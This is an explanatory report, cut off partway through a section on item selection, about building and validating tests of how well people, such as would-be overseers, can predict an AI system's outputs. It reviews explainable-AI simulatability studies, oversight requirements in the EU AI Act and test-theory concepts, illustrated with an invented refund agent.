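# Measuring how well people can predict an AI system: building and validating a test

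## Predicting an AI system as a test of understanding it

A prediction test measures how well a person understands an AI system by asking them to predict what it will do. The person reads an input, such as a loan application or a customer's message, and states the output they expect. The answer is correct if it matches the system's actual output, even if that output is wrong. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make AI decisions understandable to people, have run such tasks since the late 2010s. They call the degree to which people can predict a system its simulatability.

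Most of that work compares explanation methods. People predict a system's behavior with one kind of explanation, with another or with none, and the best method is the one that yields the best predictions. Using the same task to measure the people is less common. The target model is the AI system whose behavior people predict, a rater is a person who takes the test by predicting that behavior, and an overseer is a person whose job is to supervise the target model in use and step in when it errs. An employer could have a would-be overseer take the test as a rater to find out whether that person understands the target model, but would then need to know what the score means and how far to rely on it.

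*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes how a questionnaire about fairness metrics was developed. It sorts the questions researchers use to test understanding into three types: fact questions about terminology, prediction questions about what the system will do, and articulation questions that require a free-text explanation. It reports that there are no shared guidelines for building such questionnaires, and that existing ones vary widely in how they mix and score their items.

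### Why prediction counts as evidence

Someone who understands how a system decides can work out what it will do in a new case, while someone who doesn't has to guess or assume that it will do whatever seems sensible. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a study of five explanation methods, Hase and Bansal (2020) make the strong claim that being able to predict a model's outputs on new inputs indicates that a person understands why the model produces them.

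Psychologists call a person's inner picture of how a system behaves a mental model. It need not match how the system works internally. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out that people use a refrigerator's controls without knowing its thermodynamic cycle, and that most people could predict whether a large language model will label a given post as political, even though a brain and a neural network have little in common. On this view, a mental model is good if it lets a person answer "what if" questions about the system, and a prediction test consists of some of those questions.

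However, a person may predict a system well despite misunderstanding how it works. The review *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) cites a 1988 study by Berry and Broadbent in which operators could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Popowski and colleagues note that folk theories, the informal beliefs people form about complex algorithms such as those that order social media feeds, are often incomplete but can still help people predict. This matters for an overseer because a mistaken understanding can produce correct predictions on every case in the test and wrong ones on later cases.

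People can also understand a system better than they can predict it. Someone may know that a system picks at random among three replies and still name the right reply only one time in three. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict it any better.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) treat the link between performance and the quality of a mental model as a hypothesis that researchers should test, for instance by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers. They regard prediction as an efficient way to examine a mental model, and advise testers to collect a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction. This seems to give prediction the right weight. A run of correct predictions on well-chosen cases is evidence of understanding that is easy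 to collect and hard to fake by sounding knowledgeable, but it doesn't show how the person arrived at the answers.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two standard forms of the task come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), a paper on how to evaluate claims that a system is interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed giving ordinary people simplified tasks, which would be cheaper than a trial with, say, doctors making real diagnoses, and closer to human use than a computed proxy such as the number of features in a model. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different,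 desired output. Doshi-Velez and Kim added "and related variants", which left the format open.

Later studies asked people to predict the model's output on an edited input instead of asking them to edit the input. Hase and Bansal, who knew of no earlier measurement of counterfactual simulatability, made the edits themselves because this scales better than collecting and checking creative answers. They also changed the forward task. Many explanations reveal the model's output on the case they explain, so people can read the answer instead of predicting it. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

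Current work still uses prediction tasks. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the target model answers questions about a passage of text. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and an edited question about the same passage, and predicts the model's answer to the edited question. The predictor then repeats the task with an explanation of the original answer added. The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The explanation is optional, and simulation can be defined without it. Forward simulation is predicting the target model's output on a new input, and counterfactual simulation is predicting its output on a changed input after seeing its output on the original.

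Take an invented case. A shop uses an AI agent to approve or refuse refund requests. Company policy is to refund any purchase that the customer returns within 30 days with a receipt, whatever the price, and to refuse everything else. The agent follows the policy 90% of the time. A tester could ask a rater these two questions about it:

| | Forward item | Counterfactual item |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | A customer wants $40 back for a coat bought 12 days ago, receipt attached | The same request, the agent's decision to approve it, and a copy of the request with the amount raised to $400 |
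| Question | Will the agent approve or refuse? | Will the agent approve or refuse the $400 request? |
| What the policy requires | Approve | Approve |
| What the agent did | Approved | Refused |

Each question is one item on the test. The bottom row records the target model's behavior and serves as the answer key. The tester scores predictions against it and ignores the policy row. A rater who knows only the policy will answer "approve" twice and get one item right, while a rater who has noticed that the agent tends to refuse large claims can get both right.

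In the 2017 version of the counterfactual task, the tester would instead ask raters what must change for the agent to refuse the $40 request. One rater might raise the amount, another might remove the receipt, and a third might move the purchase back by a month. The tester would have to run the agent on every suggestion and compare people who had in effect answered different questions. With a fixed edit, the tester gives every rater the same item and runs the agent on only one changed request.

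### What oversight asks of a person

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. According to the paper, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out.

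*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) divides the requirement into four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, which for the refund agent could be a working button that reverses a decision. They also need self-control, including the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. The fourth condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. This includes understanding the system well enough to know what it is doing, what state it is in and what an intervention would bring about, but it does not require perfect knowledge.

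A prediction test is relevant to part of that one condition. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer searches a stream of mostly ordinary behavior for cues that something is wrong. Success depends on whether the cues are available and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. A person who can predict that the refund agent will mishandle large claims knows where to look, which should help them notice and interpret the cues, but not if their screen leaves out the claim amount. Popowski and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, also warn that detecting an AI system's errors and predicting its behavior are distinct tasks. Someone who has never read the policy could predict that the agent will refuse the $400 request without recognizing that the refusal is wrong.

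Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires that high-risk AI systems be provided to the organisations that use them in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this wording as of 27 July 2026. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, with a view to detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. This is the closest the article comes to a prediction task, because overseers can recognise performance as unexpected only if they had an expectation. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, and a good prediction score would not show that they can do any of these.

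Organisations that use the systems have a companion duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither provision includes a test for showing that an overseer has the required understanding or competence.

As of December 2026, neither duty applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes how an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both lists, so the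 shop would want the agent's overseer to understand it for its own reasons, not because the Act requires it.

### What the score describes

A prediction test measures predictive understanding, which is a person's ability to predict a given target model in a given domain from given information. Each part of this definition limits what a score can mean. If a rater named Ana does well on a test of the refund agent, her score does not apply to her colleagues, even those who took the same training. It also does not apply to another shop's agent, or to this agent after its developer replaces the model that runs it. The score covers only refund requests, so if the shop later has the agent answer delivery complaints, Ana may predict its responses no better than anyone else. The score also depends on the information she had. If she could consult 50 past decisions during the test but will do the job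 without them, her score does not show how well she will predict the agent on the job.

How accurately people predict a model depends heavily on the model. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted some algorithms accurately, including complex ones built on language models, but their accuracy was close to chance on others, including some that only counted words. A score of 75% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system the person was predicting.

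Knowledge of the task is the most troublesome of several other things that can be mistaken for predictive understanding. A rater who has read the refund policy but never seen the agent at work can expect to predict its response to 90 of 100 randomly drawn requests by answering as the policy requires. This rater is using the task-solving shortcut, scoring well by working out the right answer to the task with no knowledge of the target model. A rater who has studied the agent for weeks might score 95, so only the extra five points would reflect the understanding the tester hopes to measure. The problem gets worse as the target model becomes more accurate, because knowing the system and knowing the task lead to different answers in fewer cases.

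General knowledge about AI is different from the ability to predict a particular system. An engineer may be able to explain how language models work and what usually goes wrong with them, and so do well on the fact questions that *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* describes, without knowing what this agent does with a $400 claim. A shop clerk who has watched the agent for a month may know how it handles that claim but be unable to say what a language model is. Engineers might still learn a new system faster, which a tester could check by comparing people's scores on the fact questions with their scores on predicting the system.

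Trust and the feeling of understanding are the easiest to measure, since a questionnaire is enough, but they are poor substitutes for actual understanding. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a six-item scale for how predictable a system seems to its user, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then had 200 people use a system that classifies the sentiment of text, varying whether it explained its outputs and how much randomness it contained. Explanations changed how predictable people found the system but not how accurately they predicted it. More randomness made their predictions worse without making the system seem less predictable. People who found the system more predictable did tend to predict it better, but those who trusted it more predicted it less well.

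Hase and Bansal found a similar gap when they asked people to rate explanations. The ratings did not appear to track how much the explanations helped people with counterfactual items. An overseer's report of feeling comfortable with the refund agent gives the shop little more than a reason to test that overseer.

### Ranking explanations and ranking people

Given a table of predictions with a row for each rater and a column for each item, a researcher can average over the raters to learn which explanation helps most, and an employer can average over the items to learn which rater predicts best. A task that works for comparing explanations may not work for comparing people.

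Suppose that 40 raters predict the refund agent's behavior without an explanation and then with one, and nearly all of them improve from about 60% to about 70% correct. The explanation clearly helps, but the data are useless for choosing an overseer, because the raters' scores are almost the same and the small differences are mostly luck. If the scores instead ranged from 55% to 95%, and the raters stayed in the same order on a second set of items, the data would rank people well. However, with scores this spread out, an average gain of a few points from the explanation could easily go undetected.

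Psychologists call this pattern the reliability paradox, after *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017), which studied tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a printed word that itself names a color. As *Reliability and statistical power* explains, people are slower to name blue ink when the word is "red", and even a small experiment will show this. But when researchers measure the size of the slowdown twice in the same people, the two measurements often agree poorly. The effect is easy to demonstrate partly because it varies little between people. *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* points out that studies of individual differences therefore need participants who differ, even though an experimental effect is easier to detect in a group of similar people.

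Studies of explanations have followed the experimenter's side of this advice, sometimes by design. Hase and Bansal recruited trained undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and screened out those who did not understand the procedure. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) went further and told annotators to judge only what an explanation logically entails. Their task was to infer a model's answer to a new question from its explanation of an earlier answer, and they had disagreed about whether certain explanations settled the new answer. When an explanation compared the lifespans of two animals, some annotators thought they could infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others saw no basis for it because the explanation mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. The stricter instruction is sensible when the explanation is under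 test and disagreement among annotators is noise, but in a test of people, that disagreement may be what the test should measure.

The simulatability gain is a difference between two scores, and *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* notes that researchers have often blamed difference scores for the poor reliability of experimental tasks. Ranking raters by how much an explanation helps them is therefore likely to be less reliable than ranking them by accuracy alone.

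Measuring people requires a few terms from test theory. Ability is a rater's level of predictive understanding, which the tester cannot observe and has to estimate from the rater's answers. Difficulty is how hard an item is for raters to get right. The $400 item is probably harder than the $40 one, because the policy points to the wrong answer on that item. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, puts ability and difficulty on one scale. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between raters. A tester can gauge it by checking whether raters rank in the same order on another day or on another half of the items. Validity is how well the evidence supports the way a score is interpreted and used.

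Reliability matters for comparing groups as well as for ranking individuals. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that an unreliable measure shrinks the apparent difference between groups, such as the overseers in two offices, contrary to a common belief that reliability is irrelevant to such comparisons. Redesigning a task can make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with Stroop-like tasks redesigned to force people to process the conflicting information. Two of the new tasks gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials each. Redesign may well make prediction tasks more reliable too, if testers choose items that distinguish well between raters.

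A test can be reliable without being valid. If it included only requests that the refund agent handles according to policy, it could rank raters in the same order every week, but the ranking would reflect how well they know the refund policy rather than how well they understand the agent.

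## What studies of people predicting models have found

Most evidence on how well people predict AI systems comes from experiments that compare average accuracy with and without explanations. Researchers usually report the difference with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has not shown that the explanation helps, but if it is also wide, the explanation may still help a lot.

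Experiments from before 2025 mostly used models far simpler than today's language models and AI agents, and many of those models chose between only two labels. The accuracy figures are now only of historical interest, but the experiments' designs are still useful for building a prediction test because they show how easily something other than understanding can raise or lower a score.

### Learning from the model's answers

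In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues asked 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about images. Each worker saw 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test, all paired with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others picked its exact answer from a list of 1,000.

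Feedback during practice greatly improved workers' predictions. Workers who never saw the model's answers during practice predicted 21% of its exact answers in the test, while those who saw the answer after each practice prediction got 51%. Feedback also raised accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right from 63% to 76%. Always naming the model's most common answer to a given question would have scored 31% on exact answers, so the workers with feedback had apparently learned more than the most common answers. One of them commented that the model seemed to pick the brightest color in the picture.

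The exact-answer task also left little room for the task-solving shortcut. The researchers paired the questions with random images, and earlier work had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense. If a picture contains no umbrella, "What color is the umbrella?" has no right answer for a worker to find, so the worker has to know how the model responds to such questions.

Explanations made no significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers and two kinds of heat map, which mark the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Workers who got feedback and an explanation did about as well as those who got feedback alone, and an explanation without feedback didn't clearly help either. The results appear in a chart with overlapping intervals and no effect sizes are given, so it is hard to tell how large a benefit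 the study could have missed. When the researchers piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

The feedback result is more encouraging for measuring people, because a test of predictive understanding should give higher scores to people who know the model better, and this one did. Its scores would still rank the workers poorly, because each worker predicted the model's answers to only one question. The model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, so a worker with that question had an easier test than one with "What time is it?"

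### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Hase and Bansal saw two problems with the earlier experiments. In three of them, including the one on image questions, people saw explanations for the same inputs on which they then had to predict the model's output, so an explanation could reveal the answer. None of the experiments compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. Hase and Bansal's own experiment, published in 2020, followed four rules meant to ensure that any improvement in people's predictions came from the explanations.

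They tested 32 trained undergraduates on two models. One model labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records, a form of tabular data, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80% of the time. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the model's behavior near one input with a simple weighted sum, and shows the student the five features used and their weights.
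- Anchor gives a short rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output.
- The prototype method shows the stored example that the model treats as most similar to the input. It needs a model built around such examples.
- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward test, students first studied 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without being able to look back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test had no separate learning phase. Students saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version.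 They then answered the same items again with an explanation of the model's original output.

The first rule was to test students only on inputs that had not been explained, and the second was to measure each student's baseline accuracy before providing any explanations.

The third rule kept students from scoring well by solving the task instead of predicting the model. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that, within each label, the model was right on half and wrong on half. A student who perfectly judged whether each review was positive, and gave that as the prediction, would therefore score 50%. In the counterfactual test, an edit had a 50% chance of changing the model's output, so always predicting "no change" would also score about 50%.

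The fourth rule required students to answer every item. An earlier experiment let people skip inputs when they felt unable to predict the model's output, which favors explanations that are precise about a few cases but don't cover the rest.

These rules solve most of the problem, but they don't control for practice. Every student took the test first without explanations and then with them, and no group repeated it without explanations. Students might have improved just from studying the 16 examples twice or from thinking about the same items again. Several conditions showed almost no improvement between rounds, which is some evidence against a large practice effect but doesn't rule out one of a few points.

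### Two clear gains among twenty comparisons

Ten of the students took a second test with a different model and explanation method. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 39 test sessions and 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, students predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test.

Only two improvements were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11.3 points (interval 2.4 to 20.1) across the forward and counterfactual tests. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (interval 1.0 to 18.1) across both models. The composite method, which gave students the most information, produced no clear gain in any comparison.

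Two items suggest why an explanation might help in one case and not in another. The model had labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME had identified "funny" and "moment" as the main reasons. The edited version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers". With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six. For another review, LIME gave only tiny weights to individual words, including the ones the edit would change, so students had no reason to expect the label to flip. The label did flip, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were correct.

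The two clear gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons. They estimated the effect of each of the five methods on reviews, on income records, in the forward test and in the counterfactual test. Even if no explanation had any effect, on average one of the twenty comparisons would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The comparisons overlap, since the researchers grouped the same responses first by model and then by test. But a standard correction for just the ten comparisons in one grouping would require p < 0.005, and the two gains have p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. These results justify testing LIME and prototypes again, but they don't establish that either one works.

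The other eighteen results are just as uncertain. For the decision boundary method on movie reviews, the estimate was a loss of 1.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 15.2 to a gain of 11.3, so the method could have made students' predictions much worse or helped them as much as LIME appeared to. The intervals are wide mainly because few students saw each combination of method and model, in some cases only about three. Hase and Bansal themselves urged caution for this reason.

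Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income records. The ratings may therefore have been unrelated to accuracy or modestly related to it. Students gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations did not clearly help them predict the system's outputs.

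### Explanations that people can use

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected to the fixed order of Hase and Bansal's test and put each participant in only one condition. They also stopped showing participants the correct labels, which do not affect what the model will do. Of their 1,150 online participants, about 240 per task passed the screening, or roughly 30 in each condition.

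In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on seven new ones. Some participants also saw a heat map, made by one of six methods, with each of the first five images, but nobody saw heat maps while predicting. To score a method, the researchers divided the accuracy of participants who saw its heat maps by the accuracy of those who saw none. They call this ratio utility, and a value above 1 means the heat maps helped.

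The results differed greatly between three tasks:

- One model told huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people without heat maps predicted 63% of its outputs and those with a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84%. Grad-CAM's utility was 1.34, and two other methods also helped significantly.
- Another model distinguished two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. Three methods helped significantly, but the best had a utility of only 1.13.
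- A third model distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and made many errors. None of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues give p-values for these comparisons in their main text, but no intervals. They also gave one group heat maps unrelated to the model. This group did slightly worse than people without heat maps on two tasks and slightly better on the third, so the gains from Grad-CAM probably didn't come from having more to look at.

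Their proposed explanation is that a heat map shows which part of an image the model uses but not which feature of that part matters. Once people notice that the model relies on the snow, they know the rule. If they learn that it relies on a fox's ears, they still have to find out what about the ears matters, and the ears of the two species look alike. Consistent with this explanation, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more similar across the two classes. But there were only three tasks, so other differences between them could be responsible.

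Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people more ways to learn about the model. They recruited 173 online workers, about 25 per group, to predict whether a model would label a hotel review as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task themselves, so knowing the task helped little. After predicting, workers edited the review to make the model less confident in its label, and watched the model's output change as they typed. They saw about 225 versions of the reviews over the experiment, far more than the 16 examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

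Even so, explanations did not clearly improve their predictions. The researchers tested one kind of explanation for a simple word-counting model and four kinds for BERT, an early language model. The estimated effects ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.4, and no interval went above a gain of 8.8. This is stronger evidence against large benefits than Hase and Bansal's data. However, workers without explanations correctly predicted only 57% of BERT's outputs and 53% of the simpler model's, barely better than guessing, so the task may have been too hard for the explanations to make a visible difference.

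The editing task gave a different result. One group saw lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label, which the researchers took from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. After the lists were removed, this group still flipped BERT's label on 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for workers who had never seen an explanation. The estimated difference was 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). The group was no better than those workers at predicting BERT's outputs, with an estimated effect of −1.7 points (interval −6.9 to 3.6).

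Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of the associations a model relies on without learning how they combine to produce an output. That seems plausible, because someone who remembers that a certain word pushes BERT toward "fake" can add or delete that word, but still can't predict how BERT will classify a review with a dozen such words, some pushing it toward "fake" and others away. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the output of a model with two features but not one with eight. Changing a model's output and predicting it are therefore separate abilities, and a test of one may miss differences in the other.

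### Reading an explanation and remembering it

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) separately measured the benefit of seeing an explanation while predicting and the benefit of having studied one beforehand. The researchers asked 340 people to predict how small neural networks would classify wines and mushrooms. They replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge. Some participants saw rules, shown as a decision tree with thresholds such as an alcohol content above 11. Others saw weights, which are numbers that each attribute is multiplied by before the results are added. A third group saw a mixture of the two.

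Each participant made 40 forward predictions and learned the model's output after each one. The explanation was visible on some trials and hidden on others, where participants had to rely on memory. Rules helped much more when participants could see them. With the decision tree on screen, participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs, compared with 63.9% of each without it. Participants who had learned weights did about equally well with or without the explanation in view.

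Neither format was better overall. When the explanation was hidden, weights beat rules on wine by 72.3% to 63.9%. When it was visible, rules beat weights on mushrooms by 78.7% to 65.6%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, because the mushroom model's output depended less linearly on the attributes, which is hard to express as a weighted sum. Their charts show 95% intervals, and the p-values for these differences are all below 0.005.

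An open-book test and a closed-book test of the same model may rank people differently. If an overseer will have the decision tree on screen at work, a closed-book test would partly measure how well they memorized it.

The participants also did 40 counterfactual trials in the older format, changing one attribute to try to flip the model's output. On wine, those who had learned weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, and those who had learned rules succeeded 26.8% of the time. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. These percentages can't be compared directly with the forward scores, since a random edit doesn't have a 50% chance of success.

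In interviews with 24 students beforehand, some said they reused an edit they had made on an earlier trial. The researchers built a computer model of participants' reasoning that attributed about 43% of the counterfactual trials in the rules group to this habit. If that estimate is right, low scores partly reflect people saving effort, and the same people might do better with a stronger incentive.

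Everyone in this experiment saw explanations at some point, so it can't show how well people would have done from feedback alone, which was so effective in the experiment on image questions. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Excluding them makes sense when comparing explanations, but it probably removed some of the variation between people that a test of raters needs.

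### Predicting an AI and predicting a person

An overseer's accuracy in predicting an AI is easier to judge when compared with how well people predict a human doing the same task. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Human control redressed*, using a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After playing 30 rounds, 119 students watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped between halfway and three quarters of the way through, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. They received no explanations and no feedback on their predictions.

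The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often but flew differently. The human tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground to the pad. The students correctly predicted about 67% of the human's landings and 58% of the AI's. In a statistical model of the results, the difference was 9 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 11. The difference was about the same whether or not the students knew which pilot they were watching, so it probably came from the AI's unfamiliar flying style rather than from beliefs about AI.

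Since 60% of the landings succeeded, a student who always predicted success would have scored 60%. As a group, the students did no better than this on the AI, scoring 58%. Kandul and colleagues describe them as better than chance, which is true if chance means 50%. The students couldn't have known the success rate, and always predicting success would have missed every failure. Still, a tester who reports only percent correct could mistake such scores for a small amount of understanding.

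The students also misjudged their performance in two ways. First, they thought they had predicted about as many landings correctly for the AI as for the human, when they had done better on the human. Their average estimate was about right for the AI and slightly too low for the human. Second, the better players were overconfident. A student whose own landings succeeded 10 percentage points more often gave an estimate about 2 points higher, but was no more accurate. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that someone who is good at a task can predict an AI that does it, or that such a person would know if they couldn't. This is weak evidence about real experts, though, because most of the students never landed the ship.

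### What has changed since 2025

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on measured understanding, including forward simulation.

Newer experiments test which properties of an explanation matter, rather than whether explanations help in general. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which tell people how an input would have to differ for the output to change. A point explanation gives a single alternative value, and an interval explanation gives a range. People who saw interval explanations understood the model significantly better than a control group that saw no explanations. People who saw point explanations did not, which is consistent with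 several earlier experiments that failed to confirm the widespread belief that they help.

Researchers have also become more careful about what a correct prediction shows. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment. The researchers chose their main measure in advance, which guards against picking the best of many comparisons afterwards. That measure was forward simulation accuracy, or how often participants correctly predicted the AI's decision, over 20 trials. The researchers used a task in which neither expertise nor visual intuition could help, so people could beat chance only by learning something about how the AI decides. During the test, participants saw the explanation but not the AI's decision.

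*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) examines the difference between liking an explanation and benefiting from it. One group in its experiment received placebic explanations, which sound informative but only restate known facts. Such a group lets researchers check whether satisfaction depends on an explanation's content or only on its presence, much as the unrelated heat maps let them check this for accuracy.

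Language models can now explain their own answers in words, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests such explanations with both people and language models as predictors. *ConSim* (2025) replaces people altogether with a language model, which reads a description of the task, studies examples of the target model's outputs and then predicts its outputs on new inputs. This makes it practical to compare many explanation methods. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanations, which would make their accuracy a poor guide to how much an explanation helps. A language model's score also doesn't show what a particular overseer understands, so this method can't measure how well people predict a model.

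In a newer study without explanations, Popowski and colleagues found that people predict some feed-ranking algorithms far better than others. This suggests that differences between target models may matter more than the few-point differences between explanation methods that researchers have spent years trying to detect.

### Group averages and individual scores

The table lists the main results of the six experiments. The predictions-per-person column counts only test items, except for Arora and colleagues' figure, which also includes predictions made during training.

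| Study | People | Predictions per person | Accuracy for comparison | Main effects, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 280 | 50 | 21% of exact answers without feedback | Feedback: +30. Explanations: no significant effect |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | 16 or 32 of each type | 70% forward, 63% counterfactual | LIME on income records: +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1). Prototypes on counterfactual items: +9.5 (1.0 to 18.1) |
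| Arora and colleagues | 173 | 30 | 57% for BERT | Word lists, on prediction: −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6). Word lists, on flipping the label: +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |
| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 | 21 | 63% for huskies and wolves, third round | Grad-CAM: +21 in the third round. No method helped on foxes |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | 340 | 40 forward, 40 counterfactual | 64% with rules hidden | Rules in view: +15 on mushrooms, +11 on wine |
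| Kandul and colleagues | 119 | 20 for the AI, 20 for the human | 58% for the AI | Human instead of AI: +9 (about 7 to 11) |

Almost none of these studies reports how reliable an individual's score is. The intervals in the table are for group averages. Recruiting more people narrows those intervals but doesn't make any one person's score more precise, because that depends on the number and quality of the items the person answers. If a rater would get 70% right in the long run, chance alone would put their score on a test of 32 independent items between about 54% and 86% in 19 cases out of 20. Two raters whose scores differ by 15 points on such a test may be equally good.

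Bin Rawshan and colleagues came closest to measuring individuals. They fitted their computer model of reasoning to each participant separately, with settings for traits such as how easily the person forgets and how much they value speed over accuracy. Average simulated and human scores across the 12 experimental conditions had a correlation of 0.91, but this doesn't show that a participant would get similar settings from a second set of trials.

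Researchers could check some of this without new experiments, because Hase and Bansal, Colin and colleagues, and Kandul and colleagues have released their data. If the data identify who gave each answer, researchers could compare each person's scores on two halves of the items.

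## Choosing inputs for forward-simulation items

The ranking of two raters on a forward-simulation test can reverse when the tester changes only the share of inputs on which the target model errs. The tester therefore has to choose that share based on what the score is for.

### From a population of inputs to a set of items

The tester first defines the population of inputs, meaning all the cases the score should cover. For the refund agent, this could be every request customers send through the shop's website in a year. Writing the definition down makes the tester settle questions that are easy to miss, such as whether to include requests in other languages or the wave of returns after Christmas.

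The tester then draws a large random sample from this population, runs the agent on it and records each decision. Using past logs instead takes less work, but it only works if the agent hasn't changed since and the logs contain its own decisions rather than a clerk's corrections. If the agent's answer to the same request varies from run to run, the tester needs more than one run per request to build the answer key.

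To sort the requests, someone has to work out what the policy requires in each case and compare it with what the agent did. A sample of 2,000 might give these counts:

| | Policy requires approval | Policy requires refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approved | 1,240 | 40 |
| Agent refused | 160 | 560 |

The agent followed the policy on 1,800 requests and deviated from it on 200. A random sample of 40 items would include about four deviations, too few to show whether a rater can predict them. Drawing ten items from each cell of the table gives 20 deviations and 20 policy-following cases, which is how Hase and Bansal balanced their items. The cells separate approvals from refusals because most of the agent's errors may be of one kind. If all 20 deviations were wrongful refusals, and the other 20 items were half approvals and half refusals, a rater who always answered "refuse" would score 75%.

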